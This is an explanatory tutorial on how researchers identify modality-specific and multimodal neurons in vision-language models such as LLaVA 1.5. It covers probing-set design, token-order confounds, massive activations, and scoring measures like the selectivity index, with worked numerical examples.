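# How to Find Modality-Specific and Multimodal Neurons in Large Neural Networks

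## What counts as a modality-specific or a multimodal neuron

A multimodal language model accepts images, audio or video as well as text. For example, LLaVA, Qwen2-VL and InternVL accept images, and Qwen2-Audio accepts audio. Each kind of input is a modality. The model converts every input into tokens and passes them all through one network. Each token is a vector that represents a piece of a word, a patch of an image or a stretch of audio.

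That network contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, each of which outputs one number, its activation, for every token. A modality-specific neuron responds to, or matters for, one modality much more than the others. A multimodal neuron responds to, or matters for, two or more modalities. In the strict sense, it does so for the same concept in each, such as a photograph of a doughnut and the word "doughnut". Researchers look for both kinds to find out how a network that learned mostly from text handles pictures, and where it combines the two. Some also want to edit particular neurons to change the model's answers. *Towards Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey by Dang, Huang and colleagues (2024), lists the neuron as one of five levels at which people analyse these models, alongside tokens, embeddings, layers and whole architectures.

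Researchers have not agreed on a single test for either modality-specific or multimodal neurons. Studies use the same label for different measurements, so a neuron can pass one test and fail another.

### The feed-forward block and its neurons

A transformer, the network design behind these models, is a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step lets every token take in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token separately. Huang, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *MINER*, a search for modality-specific neurons in Qwen2-VL and Qwen2-Audio, write the block (leaving out normalisation) as

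$$t^{\,l+1} = a^{l} + W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{Act}(W_{\text{in}}\,a^{l})$$

Here $a^l$ is a token's vector, of length $d$, after the attention step in layer $l$. The input matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ turns it into a longer list of $N$ numbers. The activation function $\mathrm{Act}$ transforms each number separately; a simple version replaces negative numbers with zero. The output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ turns the $N$ numbers back into a vector of length $d$, which the block adds to $a^l$.

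A neuron is one of the $N$ positions in the middle. Neuron $n$ has a row $r_n$ in the input matrix and a column $c_n$ in the output matrix. Its activation is $h_n = \mathrm{Act}(r_n \cdot a)$, and the block's output is the sum $h_1c_1 + h_2c_2 + \dots + h_Nc_N$. The row determines which tokens the neuron responds to, and the column determines what the neuron adds to them.

Suppose a toy neuron has row (0.5, −1, 2) and column (0.3, 0, −0.2), in a network whose activation function replaces negatives with zero. For a token with vector (2, 1, 0.5), the dot product with the row is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so the activation is 1 and the neuron adds (0.3, 0, −0.2) to the token. For a token with vector (0, 1, 0.25), the dot product is −0.5, so the activation is zero and the neuron adds nothing.

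Llama-family models, including LLaVA's language model, have a third matrix in each block. Its output multiplies the activation function's output, neuron by neuron, before $W_{\text{out}}$ applies. A neuron's activation could therefore mean its value before or after this multiplication. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) uses the value before it, which is the activation function's output.

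### How an image enters the language backbone

LLaVA joins two existing models. One is the image half of CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with their captions. The other is Vicuna, a language model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, the paper that introduced LLaVA, connected them with a single matrix:

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

In LLaVA, whose language backbone is Vicuna, $Z_v$ holds the feature vectors that CLIP produces for the patches of an image. Multiplying $Z_v$ by $W$ gives the image tokens $H_v$, which are vectors of the same length as Vicuna's word embeddings. The image tokens join the text tokens in one sequence, and every layer of Vicuna applies the same matrices to both.

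LLaVA 1.5, the version most neuron studies use, keeps this plan. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single matrix with a small two-layer network and raised the image size to 336 × 336 pixels. At that size, CLIP divides the image into a 24 × 24 grid (*Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026), which gives 576 tokens. The 7B version of the backbone has 32 layers and the CLIP encoder has 24 (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026).

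Not every model keeps such a grid. InstructBLIP compresses an image into 32 tokens, so in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023) could draw a neuron's activations as a heatmap over the image for LLaVA but not for InstructBLIP.

Training order affects what a neuron can be, because Vicuna's neurons already had functions in text before any image token reached them. In the first stage, the LLaVA team trained only the connecting matrix $W$, on about 595,000 image-text pairs. In the second stage, they trained both $W$ and Vicuna on 158,000 instruction examples, while CLIP stayed fixed. Each Vicuna neuron keeps its position in the multimodal model, and *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) uses this one-to-one correspondence to compare the neurons that inference tasks activate in a text model with those they activate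 in its vision-language counterpart.

Xu and colleagues searched 352,256 neurons in LLaVA 1.5 7B (32 layers of 11,008). They repeated the analysis on InternVL 2.5 8B, which has 458,752 (32 layers of 14,336). Neither total includes the image encoder or the connector.

### The origin of the question in CLIP

The idea of a multimodal neuron comes from neuroscience. In 2005, Quiroga and colleagues described in *Nature* neurons in the human brain that responded to particular people, such as Halle Berry, whether the patient saw a photograph, a drawing or the written name. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported similar neurons in CLIP in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*.

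They found such neurons in every CLIP model they examined and focused on a mid-sized one, RN50-x4. Its image half is a convolutional network, an older design than the transformer, so their neurons are units in its final convolutional layer, not in a feed-forward block. They did not study CLIP's text half. "Text" in their article means words inside pictures, so a neuron that responds to the text "spider" responds to an image of that word.

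OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, the post that accompanied the article, defines the team's two main tools. The first, feature visualisation, adjusts an input image by gradient-based optimisation to maximise a neuron's activation, and the resulting picture hints at what activates the neuron. For the second, the team ran a large image collection through the network and looked at the images that activated the neuron most. The team also rendered English words as images and noted which words activated each neuron most.

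The best-known neuron responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him, spiders and the written word "spider". A yellow neuron responds to the colour and to images of the words "banana" and "lemon". Others respond to emotions (a happiness neuron fires for smiles and for the word "joy") or to regions of the world, through place names, architecture, clothing and unlabelled maps. To see how typical such cases were, Goh and colleagues checked a sample of 50 neurons from the layer. They classed 76% as interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%) and a further 18% as polysemantic, meaning that each neuron responds to several unrelated things. They could not interpret the remaining 6%. These shares are rough because the sample was small and the researchers relied on their own judgement.

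A CLIP neuron that fires for waste containers also responds to the words "trash", "waste" and "garbage", so researchers overlaid "trash" on ImageNet photographs, changing under 8% of the pixels on average. CLIP then classified 95.4% of 1,000 test images as waste containers. The added text affects the whole network, so the result is only indirect evidence of the neuron's role, but it shows that written words can override the rest of a picture.

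These methods depend on a person looking at each neuron, and at more than the few images that activate it most. For a neuron that responds to Donald Trump, the researchers labelled about 650 images by hand, drawn from across the range of activations. Over 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations related to him, while weaker activations came from associates such as Mike Pence. For a neuron that responds most to the word "Ghana", they labelled more than 400 images. Its strongest activations came from flags and country names, but its medium activations, which are far more common, were mostly about ethnicity, which the top images alone would not have shown. Finding enough images at the extremes of the activation range meant checking activations for millions of images.

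The team labelled more than 1,500 images to plot three neurons, according to the contributions list in the published article. At 500 images per neuron, the 352,256 neurons of LLaVA 1.5 7B would take about 176 million labels. The team also struggled to make feature visualisation work on the largest CLIP models. Later researchers therefore used programs to score every neuron and inspected only a sample.

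Examining neurons one at a time can also miss a concept. CLIP often recognises that a photograph shows San Francisco, but an OpenAI team reported finding no San Francisco neuron. The team suspected that the information lies in a direction across many neurons or in some more complicated structure.

### Why the search moved to the language backbone

Most later work searches the feed-forward blocks of the language backbone and leaves out the image encoder. Huang and colleagues give three reasons. First, earlier research on text models had located distinct, recoverable pieces of knowledge in feed-forward layers. Second, image and text appear to become aligned inside the language model, not in the connector. Third, comparing modalities requires one set of neurons that processes all of them, which an encoder for a single modality cannot provide. LLaVA's CLIP encoder, for example, never receives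 text tokens.

The second reason comes from Schwettmann and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*. They attached a vision encoder to a language model trained only on text and kept the language model's weights fixed. Inside the language model, they found feed-forward neurons that respond to particular image content and add the matching word concept to the token's vector. Changing those neurons' activity could remove the concept from the model's captions. Since the language model never trained on images, its part in translating images into words must use mechanisms it learned from text.

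However, a researcher who searches only LLaVA's backbone cannot tell how much of the alignment between pictures and text found there comes from the encoder. CLIP's training aligns pictures with captions, so the vectors that the backbone receives may already carry some of that alignment. The researcher also misses any neuron inside the encoder that behaves like the Spider-Man neuron.

### Responding, contributing and being necessary

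The claim that a neuron is "visual" can rest on any of three measurements, and the notation from the feed-forward block helps to distinguish them.

The simplest criterion is how a neuron responds. Xu and colleagues call a neuron visual if its activations are high on image tokens and low on text tokens. This criterion uses only the activation $h_n$ and ignores the column $c_n$. It is also a matter of degree. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), which searches for neurons that respond more to inputs from some cultures than from others, defines its target as selective activity and explicitly does not claim that the neurons serve culture alone. Likewise, a neuron called "modality-specific" because of its response may not serve that modality alone.

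A second definition is based on how much the neuron contributes to the output when the modality is present. This depends on the product $h_nc_n$ and on how much that product raises the score of a particular output token; some versions estimate the effect with gradients. *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (2026) uses this definition. It cues the same piece of knowledge through text alone, through an image, and through both together. In each setting it ranks all the neurons in the backbone by contribution score and keeps the top 50, 100 or 1,000. The "visual neurons" are those at the top of the image ranking. A neuron can also be at the top of the text ranking, so the name means that a neuron is important when the image supplies the cue, but not necessarily only then. The paper also measures how much the sets overlap.

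A stronger claim is that a neuron is necessary for a modality. To test this, the researcher fixes the neuron's output, often at zero, and checks whether performance drops on tasks in that modality. Huang and colleagues deactivated 2% of the neurons they had identified as modality-specific, and performance fell from 0.56 to 0.24 on Qwen2-VL and from 0.69 to 0.31 on Qwen2-Audio. Drops this large show that the group matters, but showing that it matters for one modality in particular also requires comparing the losses across modalities and running a control with other neurons.

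These three properties do not always occur together. A neuron may fire on every image token while its column moves the token's vector in a direction that later layers do not use, so it responds without contributing. Two neurons may add nearly the same vector, so each contributes, but removing either one does little harm. A neuron with a small direct effect on the answer may still be needed because it feeds a later layer that the answer depends on.

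Xu and colleagues labelled neurons "unknown" if they showed no strong response to image or text tokens, even on the samples that activated them most. Pruning the 14.6% of LLaVA's neurons with at least a 60% probability of belonging to this group reduced accuracy on 1,000 questions about images from 65.6% to 58.9%. Pruning the same number of neurons at random reduced it to 54.3%. The neurons with weak responses were therefore less important than average, but removing them together still made the model less accurate.

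Research on languages supports the same conclusion. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that ablating a unit shared between languages removes a grammatical concept in many languages, while ablating a unit specific to one language has little effect. It also criticises an earlier study of speech and text for comparing input-language neurons only by their overlap, without testing whether the model relies on them.

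### Two senses of "multimodal"

In the loose sense, a multimodal neuron is active on both image and text tokens. Xu and colleagues use this sense when they label a sample multimodal if the neuron is strongly active on enough of its image tokens and enough of its text tokens. They don't consider what the tokens represent, so a neuron that fired on patches showing people and on the word "the" would count as multimodal.

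In the strict sense, a multimodal neuron responds to the same concept in both modalities. A "doughnut" neuron, for example, must activate strongly on image tokens that show doughnuts and text tokens that name them, and weakly on most other tokens. The Spider-Man neuron was interesting because it was multimodal in this sense. Pan and colleagues tested for this in LLaVA, where their multimodal neurons activated mainly on the image regions that showed what the corresponding noun named. They also checked whether the behaviour held when the position or the image changed. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment* applies the strict sense to sound, with concepts that include non-speech attributes.

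After labelling neurons in the loose sense, Xu and colleagues found that most of the examples they examined also fitted the strict one. One neuron responds to ties in both pictures and text, and another does the same for doughnuts. A third fires on zebras and on the words "walking", "running" and "standing". They also show a multimodal neuron that is polysemantic because it responds strongly to both doughnuts and carrots. Researchers must partly choose where one concept ends. For example, Xu and colleagues note that a neuron for aeroplanes and airports could be described as having two concepts or a single one, aviation.

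The neurons of Schwettmann and colleagues fit the strict sense in a different way. The neuron's row responds to image content, and its column adds the matching word to the output. Such a neuron need not be active on any text token, so a search that only compares activations on image and text tokens could label it visual. *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* instead calls a neuron multimodal if it ranks high when text and image cues arrive together, whether or not it ranks high for either cue alone.

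## Choosing the inputs and separating image tokens from text tokens

Whichever definition of a visual or multimodal neuron researchers use, they score neurons on a set of inputs called the probing set. They first choose which images and texts to include, the order in which the model receives them, and which tokens count towards each modality. Each choice can cause neurons to be mislabeled. A neuron may look visual because of what the pictures happen to show, or multimodal because attention has copied information from an image into the text tokens that follow it.

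### Unpaired and paired probing sets

An unpaired probing set, made up of texts and unrelated images, is easy to assemble, but the two halves usually differ in subject as well as modality, so the effects of subject and modality are confounded. Suppose the texts are programming exercises and the images are photographs of streets. A neuron that responds to traffic, whether in words or pictures, will fire on the images and stay near zero on the texts, so a researcher comparing the two halves would misclassify it as visual.

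A paired set combines each image with a text about the same thing. Xu and colleagues gave LLaVA 23,000 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, each together with a detailed description. Pairing makes the subjects of image and text closer but not identical, because a description leaves out most of the background and contains words such as "the" that match nothing in the picture. The pairs also came from LLaVA 1.5's training data, so the neurons may respond to them somewhat differently than to new pairs. The three kinds of cue in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* control the subject more tightly, because they all concern the same piece of knowledge.

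Image tokens and text tokens are different kinds of vector, even when their subjects match perfectly. *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared them as they enter the language backbone, before any attention step, using one image token and one text token from each of 200 examples. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles, averaged 0.21 between tokens of the same modality and 0.02 between tokens of different modalities. A linear classifier distinguished image tokens from caption tokens without error in every model and dataset tested.

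A neuron in an early layer can therefore fire on nearly all image tokens, whatever the image shows, just because the tokens share a general direction. To distinguish such a neuron from one that responds to dogs or doughnuts, a researcher also has to vary the content within each modality.

### Token order and mixing by attention

When a model processes an image and its caption together, a few layers of attention may leave the vector at a caption word describing the picture as well as the word. A neuron that responds only to picture content can then fire on that word, and the researcher will wrongly count it as multimodal.

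The order of the tokens determines where this can happen. Most language backbones use a causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so text can take in information from an image only if it comes after the image. Vision-language models usually receive the system prompt (general instructions), then the image, then the user's question, as *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) describes, so the words of interest normally come after the image. Moving the caption to the front keeps its tokens free of image information, but then the image tokens can take in information from the caption. Keeping both free of the other's information requires two separate runs.

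Researchers should check that their model has a strict left-to-right mask. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala et al., 2026) reports some attention from image tokens to text tokens in PaliGemma-3B, although the image came first. A strict left-to-right mask would make that attention zero.

Text tokens that come after an image can hold a lot of information about it. *What's in the Image?* (2024) tested this with attention knockout, which blocks attention between chosen groups of tokens. When the paper blocked the generated tokens from attending to the image tokens, so that image information could reach them only through the question, the model still achieved an F1 score of 0.4 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). When it instead blocked the question tokens from attending to the image, the model failed completely, even though the generated tokens could still attend to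 the image directly. The question tokens evidently hold a summary of the whole image, so they are a poor sample of "text only" activity.

Image tokens seem to change much less than text tokens. Shanbhag and colleagues gave PaliGemma-3B an image, which becomes 1,024 tokens, followed by a caption, and used a list of positions to separate the two. Across the first ten of the model's 18 layers, the image tokens' vectors barely changed from one layer to the next, whereas the text tokens changed sharply at layer 7. The team then copied activations from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17 and measured how far the model's predictions moved, using KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions. The average was 34.23 for text tokens and 0.20 for image tokens. Part of that gap arises because the text positions include the last one, from which the model predicts the next token. Still, the results suggest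 that in this model the main risk of mixing is in the text tokens.

Separating tokens by position is easy, but a token's position shows only where it came from. Huang and colleagues separated tokens this way and assumed, as an approximation, that attention stays within each modality, though they acknowledged that some key information crosses between modalities.

Some programs write an image as a single placeholder in the prompt and later replace it with hundreds of vectors. LLaVA 1.5 uses 576 image tokens, so every text token after the placeholder moves 575 positions to the right. A researcher who looks for the caption at its position in the original prompt will read image tokens and label them text.

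### Unequal token counts

LLaVA 1.5 turns an image into 576 tokens, so when the caption has 40 tokens, 94% of the input comes from the image. Averaging a neuron's activation over all 616 tokens therefore mostly measures its response to the image. Sums also favour the image, as do maxima, because a neuron has 576 chances to produce a high value on the image and only 40 on the caption.

When an image has 576 tokens and its caption has 40, researchers usually summarise each modality separately and then compare the summaries. They can also draw 40 image tokens at random to match the caption, or use longer texts, as Xu and colleagues did with their detailed descriptions. Separate averages do not make the two samples equally informative, because neighbouring image tokens are very similar and 576 of them provide far fewer than 576 independent observations. The number of images is a better guide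 to sample size. In models that accept images at any resolution, such as Qwen2-VL, larger images also produce more tokens, so a few large photographs can dominate an average over tokens.

### Template tokens and very large activations

A prompt also contains chat template tokens that belong to neither the image nor the user's text, such as markers for the start of the sequence, the speaker's role and the edges of the image. These tokens are the same in every example, so a neuron that responds to them will appear active in whichever modality the researcher assigns them to. Huang and colleagues treated these tokens as a separate "special" modality. Silencing the neurons they found this way reduced the models' performance more than silencing those they found after merging template tokens with text, which they took as a sign that the selection was better.

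A few of these tokens also carry enormous values. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that, in LLaMA2-7B, two fixed positions in the vectors passed between layers held values thousands of times larger than the typical magnitude of 0.2. These values appeared only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Over 100 text sequences, the largest value averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. Setting these values to zero in one layer cut average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%, but setting them to their average left it at 68.94%. The model's accuracy depends on these values as constants, and they carry almost no information about a particular input.

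Those values in the tokens' vectors originate in neurons. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) traced them in Llama-3-8B to the hidden layer of the feed-forward block in layer 2, where a few neurons produce extreme activations on the start token. Zeroing the input weights of the top five neurons reduced average accuracy on five tasks from 73.0% to 39.4%.

One such token can distort a neuron's score. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on 1,999 tokens and an activation of 1,000 on the start token. Its mean is about 1.5, but its root mean square (the square root of the average squared activation) is about 22, and its maximum is 1,000. The start token does not affect the share of tokens with an activation above zero.

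If both modalities use the same template, the distortion is similar on both sides and at least partly cancels. If the templates differ, the distortion can look like a preference for one modality. Mistral-7B, for example, has its very large activations at the first full stop when the input has no start token. When Oh and colleagues added a start token, these activations appeared there instead. A script that adds the start token to image prompts but not to plain text would therefore move a very large activation from one group of tokens to another. It is safer to use one template throughout, leave its tokens out of both modalities, and check which tokens produce each neuron's highest activations.

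Image tokens also have such spikes in some models. Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Spike*, ran 300 COCO photographs through each of 25 vision-language models. They counted a value as a spike if it was at least 100 and at least 1,000 times the layer's median. Fifteen models had no spikes on any image. These included LLaVA 1.5 7B, Qwen2-VL 7B and InternVL2 8B, which are either used in neuron studies or closely related to models that are. In the other ten, the share of images with a spike ranged from 1.7% to 100%, including 12.7% for Qwen3-VL 8B and 61.7% for InternVL3.5 8B.

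Spikes in these ten models are sensitive to small changes in the image. Across six kinds of image corruption, Ngnawé and colleagues counted 3,152 cases in which a spike appeared and 476 in which one disappeared. The model's yes-or-no answer usually stayed the same, so these changes are hard to detect from the output. A control that uses a noisy or altered image may add a spike that the original image lacked. Image tokens replaced with zeros or random vectors did not come near the condition that triggers a spike, so pixel noise and token noise are different controls.

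Other studies use a looser criterion, which compares a token's value at the fixed positions with the overall size of that token's vector. Using this criterion, *See What You Are Told* (2025) found that over 90% of the image tokens it selected lay in the background. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that such tokens are nearly identical across images, with a similarity above 0.95 before the first layer. However, Ngnawé and colleagues found that the criterion selects 83% to 100% of all image tokens in 21 of their 25 models, so it may not isolate an unusual group. Tokens that look the same in every image can still mislead neuron searches, because a neuron that fires only on them will fire on every image and seem visual.

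### Which positions to read

Xu and colleagues recorded activations at every image token and every text token. This shows which part of an image or sentence a neuron responds to, but the activations at text tokens also reflect any image information that attention has carried over.

A neuron's activity at the last token is not enough to determine which modality the neuron responds to. The model predicts the next word from that position, so information from both modalities has to reach it. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) traced how this information gets there by blocking attention between the image, the question and the last position, and measuring how much performance fell. A neuron that is active at the last position may still be important for the answer.

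Generated tokens add another confound because they depend on the image. The model will write about doughnuts when given a picture of doughnuts and about something else when given a blank image, so the two conditions differ in their text as well as their images. Supplying the same caption as input in both conditions keeps the text constant.

Huang and colleagues had a related problem finding tasks with only one modality. They used exam questions for text, but found no image-only or audio-only datasets, because the model needs some instruction. They therefore used COCO captioning with a fixed prompt for images, and recordings of speech and of vocal sounds with fixed prompts for audio. They suspected that the repeated wording of the prompts made their selection of neurons worse.

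In a left-to-right model, the prompt does not affect the activations of image tokens that come before it. Reading only those tokens is close to an image-only test, since the system prompt is the only text that can affect them. The prompt's wording matters when the researcher reads the question tokens, the last token or the model's answer, and even a short question can then favour certain neurons. For example, Shanbhag and colleagues asked "How many objects are in the image?", which might well activate neurons related to counting.

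### NeuPAT as a full example

Most of these choices appear in *NeuPAT* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a method for teaching a language model to handle images without damaging its text skills, as image training often does. In their experiments, ordinary training on image instructions lowered Qwen3-4B's average over 11 text benchmarks from 48.99 to 43.92. *NeuPAT* aims to identify the neurons that matter for text and protect them.

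They first trained the connector between the image encoder and the language model, then probed the model before the main training. The visual probing set held 2,048 random samples from LLaVA-NeXT, a collection of image instructions. The text set held 2,048 prompts divided evenly among four sources: programming tasks, mathematics problems, general instructions and a dataset for detecting false statements. Both sets went through the same chat template. The team ran the model forward only, without computing gradients or changing any weights. For each neuron and each set, they calculated

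$$s = \lVert c \rVert \cdot \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t^2}$$

where $h_t$ is the neuron's activation at token $t$, $T$ is the number of tokens in the set apart from padding (filler that makes sequences equally long), and $\lVert c \rVert$ is the length of the neuron's output column. A neuron scores highly if it is strongly active and also adds a large vector when it fires. The toy neuron with column (0.3, 0, −0.2), whose length is about 0.36, would score 0.36 if its activations on four tokens were 0, 0, 0 and 2, since their root mean square is 1.

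In each layer, Jin and colleagues took the smallest group of neurons that accounted for 80% of the total text score, and did the same for the visual score. The overlap of the two groups decided how each neuron would train:

| Group | Approximate share of neurons | Treatment during training |
|---|---|---|
| High text score only | 20% | Frozen |
| High visual score only | 20% | Trained freely |
| High score for both | 45% | Trained, with a penalty for moving away from the original weights |
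| High score for neither | 15% | Trained freely |

The resulting model averaged 49.06 on the text benchmarks, slightly above the original language model, and 61.05 on five image benchmarks, compared with 60.98 for ordinary training. To check whether the labels mattered, the team randomly assigned neurons to groups of the same sizes. On a smaller set of three text and three image benchmarks, random assignment lowered the text average from 54.41 to 50.34 and the image average from 72.73 to 70.60. The neuron scores therefore help identify which neurons to protect.

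The scores would be weaker evidence that a particular neuron responds to images, because the two sets are unpaired and differ in subject, with code and mathematics in one and pictures in the other. The score for the visual set also covers every token in it, including the questions and the template, so a neuron that responds only to words can get a high visual score. This may help explain why the shared group is the largest. The error is tolerable for deciding what to protect during training, because a neuron that processes the question text is still in use. Jin and colleagues describe the groups as approximations based on response, not as causal explanations.

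They also varied the size of the probing sets from 512 to 4,096 samples. The text average changed by at most 0.52 points and the image average by at most 0.36, with the best results at 2,048. The finished model is therefore not very sensitive to the number of samples, though individual neurons may still have changed labels.

### A worked design for a paired set

A researcher who wants to label the neurons of LLaVA 1.5 7B could start with 1,000 photographs and one caption for each, and run every pair through the model in five ways. The system prompt and template stay the same throughout, and the template tokens count towards neither modality.

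| Run | Input after the system prompt | Tokens to read | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption alone | Caption | Caption | Response to text without an image |
| Neutral prompt | Image, then "Describe the image." | Image | Response to the image |
| Own caption | Image, then its caption | Caption | Response to text that can take in the image |
| Blank image | Plain grey image, then the caption | Image and caption | Effect of having image tokens at all |
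| Mismatched caption | Image, then another image's caption | Caption | Whether image and text need to agree |

The researcher can run the caption with a blank image as well as alone, so that the caption stays in the same position as in the run with the real image. An image in front moves the caption 576 positions later, and that shift alone could change activations. For the mismatched run, the researcher can shuffle the captions so that each image and each caption still appears exactly once, then replace any pair that matches by accident, such as a photograph of a dog with the caption from another dog photograph.

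Consider three invented neurons and their average activations:

| Reading | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image tokens, real image | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Image tokens, blank image | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Caption tokens, caption alone | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Caption tokens, after own image | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Caption tokens, after blank image | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Caption tokens, after mismatched image | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

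In the run with image and caption together, neuron A seems multimodal, with an activation of 2.0 on the image tokens and 1.5 on the text tokens. On the caption alone, its activation drops to 0.2, so it responds to the picture, and attention brings that information to the text tokens. The mismatched caption gives nearly the same value as the matching one, so agreement between image and text is not the cause. An activation of 1.9 on the blank image would have suggested that neuron A responds to image tokens in general and not to what they show. Neuron B responds to text in every condition.

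Neuron C responds both to images and to text without images, so it is multimodal in the loose sense. The image-caption pairs also allow a first check of whether it is multimodal in the strict sense. For each of the 1,000 pairs, the researcher records neuron C's activation on the image tokens in the neutral-prompt run and on the caption tokens in the caption-alone run. The researcher then calculates the correlation between the two activations across all pairs. If neuron C responds to doughnuts in both forms, both activations should be high for pairs with doughnuts. Because the activations come from separate runs, attention between image and caption cannot produce the correlation.

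## Scoring neurons by how strongly they respond to each modality

Running the probing set through the model gives every neuron two lists of activations, one for image tokens and one for text tokens. To score the neuron, a researcher reduces each list to a single number and compares the two numbers. There are several ways to do each step, and different choices can rank the same neurons in opposite orders.

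### Reducing a list of activations to one number

Let $h_1, \dots, h_T$ be a neuron's activations on the $T$ tokens of one modality. Three summaries are common:

$$P = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}[h_t>0] \qquad M = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_t \qquad X = \max_t h_t$$

$P$ is the activation probability, the share of tokens on which the activation is above zero. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. $M$ is the mean and $X$ is the maximum.

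Two more hypothetical neurons, A and B, respond to the same image of 1,000 tokens. Neuron A has an activation of 0.1 on 900 tokens and zero on the rest. Neuron B has an activation of 8 on 20 tokens and zero on the rest.

| Summary | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probability | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Root mean square | 0.09 | 1.13 |
| Maximum | 0.1 | 8 |

Neuron A scores much higher on activation probability, and neuron B scores higher on every other measure. Neuron A might be responding weakly to image tokens in general, whereas neuron B looks like it responds to an object that covers 2% of the picture. Huang and colleagues object to activation probability because a neuron may be active often but weakly, while a few high activations could contribute more. Xu and colleagues, who label neurons by counting the samples that activate them strongly, show a real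 neuron like B, a text neuron in LLaVA that fires on the first word of each sentence and so is silent on most text tokens.

The mean reflects both how often a neuron activates and how strongly, so it can hide large differences in strength. Neuron B's activations are 80 times as strong as neuron A's, but its mean is less than twice as high. The maximum has the opposite weakness, since a single unusual token can determine it.

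Researchers also have to decide whether to pool the tokens of all images or to score each image separately and average the scores. Suppose a neuron fires on 10% of the tokens in a 1,200-token image and on 50% of the tokens in a 300-token image. Pooling gives 270 tokens out of 1,500, or 18%. Averaging gives 30%, because it weights both images equally.

All these summaries treat the tokens of a modality as equally important, although the model does not use them equally. Huang and colleagues therefore also calculate an attention-weighted mean:

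$$Q = \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t(i)\,h_t$$

Here $I$ is the number of tokens in the whole input, and the weight $w_t(i)$ depends on how much token $i$ attends to token $t$. For each $i$, the weights add up to 1. If three image tokens have activations of 0, 0 and 6, and their weights for a question token are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the weighted mean for that question token is 4.8, compared with a plain mean of 2. A second version instead uses how much the modality's tokens attend to token $i$.

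As written, though, the formula loses most of this effect, because Huang and colleagues compute the weights by applying softmax to attention values that have already been through softmax. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose one of 576 image tokens receives half of the attention and the others share the rest equally. After the second softmax, that token has a weight of 0.29%, and each of the others has 0.17%. The result is close to a plain mean, and in the team's comparison, the attention-weighted scores performed almost exactly like the mean.

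### Comparing the two numbers

Call the image number $a$ and the text number $b$. The selectivity index divides their difference by their sum:

$$S = \frac{a-b}{a+b}$$

The modality selectivity index is 1 for a neuron that responds only to images, −1 for one that responds only to text, and 0 for one that responds equally to both. Neuroscientists already used indices of this kind when Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) adapted one to image classifiers in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. Their version compares a unit's mean activity for its preferred class with its mean for all other classes, so it runs from 0 to 1.

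The index stays within these limits only if $a$ and $b$ cannot be negative. They could not be negative in the hidden layers of Morcos and colleagues' networks, which used an activation function that replaces negatives with zero. Many current language models instead use SiLU, which multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 and can output values down to about −0.28. A neuron with a mean of 0.10 on images and −0.08 on text would get a meaningless index of 0.18 / 0.02 = 9. Activation probabilities, root mean squares and absolute values avoid this problem. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026), a search for neurons that matter for a particular task, takes the absolute value of each activation before averaging.

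A plain difference, $a - b$, behaves quite differently from the index. Compare three neurons by their activation probabilities:

| Image tokens | Text tokens | Selectivity index | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 0.6% | 0.05% | 0.85 | 0.0055 |
| 95% | 40% | 0.41 | 0.55 |

The index is the same for the frequently active neuron in the first row and the nearly silent one in the second. The difference distinguishes them, but it is the same for the first neuron and the third, which is active on 40% of text tokens. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* divides the difference by the neuron's standard deviation, so the same difference gives a higher score in a neuron whose activity varies less. With means of 2 and 1, the score is 2 if the standard deviation is 0.5 and 0.2 if it is 5.

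Jin and colleagues normalise each neuron's visual and text scores within each layer, then subtract one from the other to get its preference and average them to get its overall importance. They found that some neurons with a preference near zero were important for both kinds of input and others were unimportant for both. The preference alone would not have separated these two groups.

Some scores with different names rank neurons identically when there are only two modalities. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* compares several scores across 25 cultural groups, including a "mean activation difference" and a "contrastive activation margin", both calculated from activation probabilities. The first is the distance between a neuron's probability for one culture and its average over all cultures. The second is the gap between the neuron's highest and second-highest probabilities.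 With only images and text, the average lies halfway between $a$ and $b$, so the first score is half the second.

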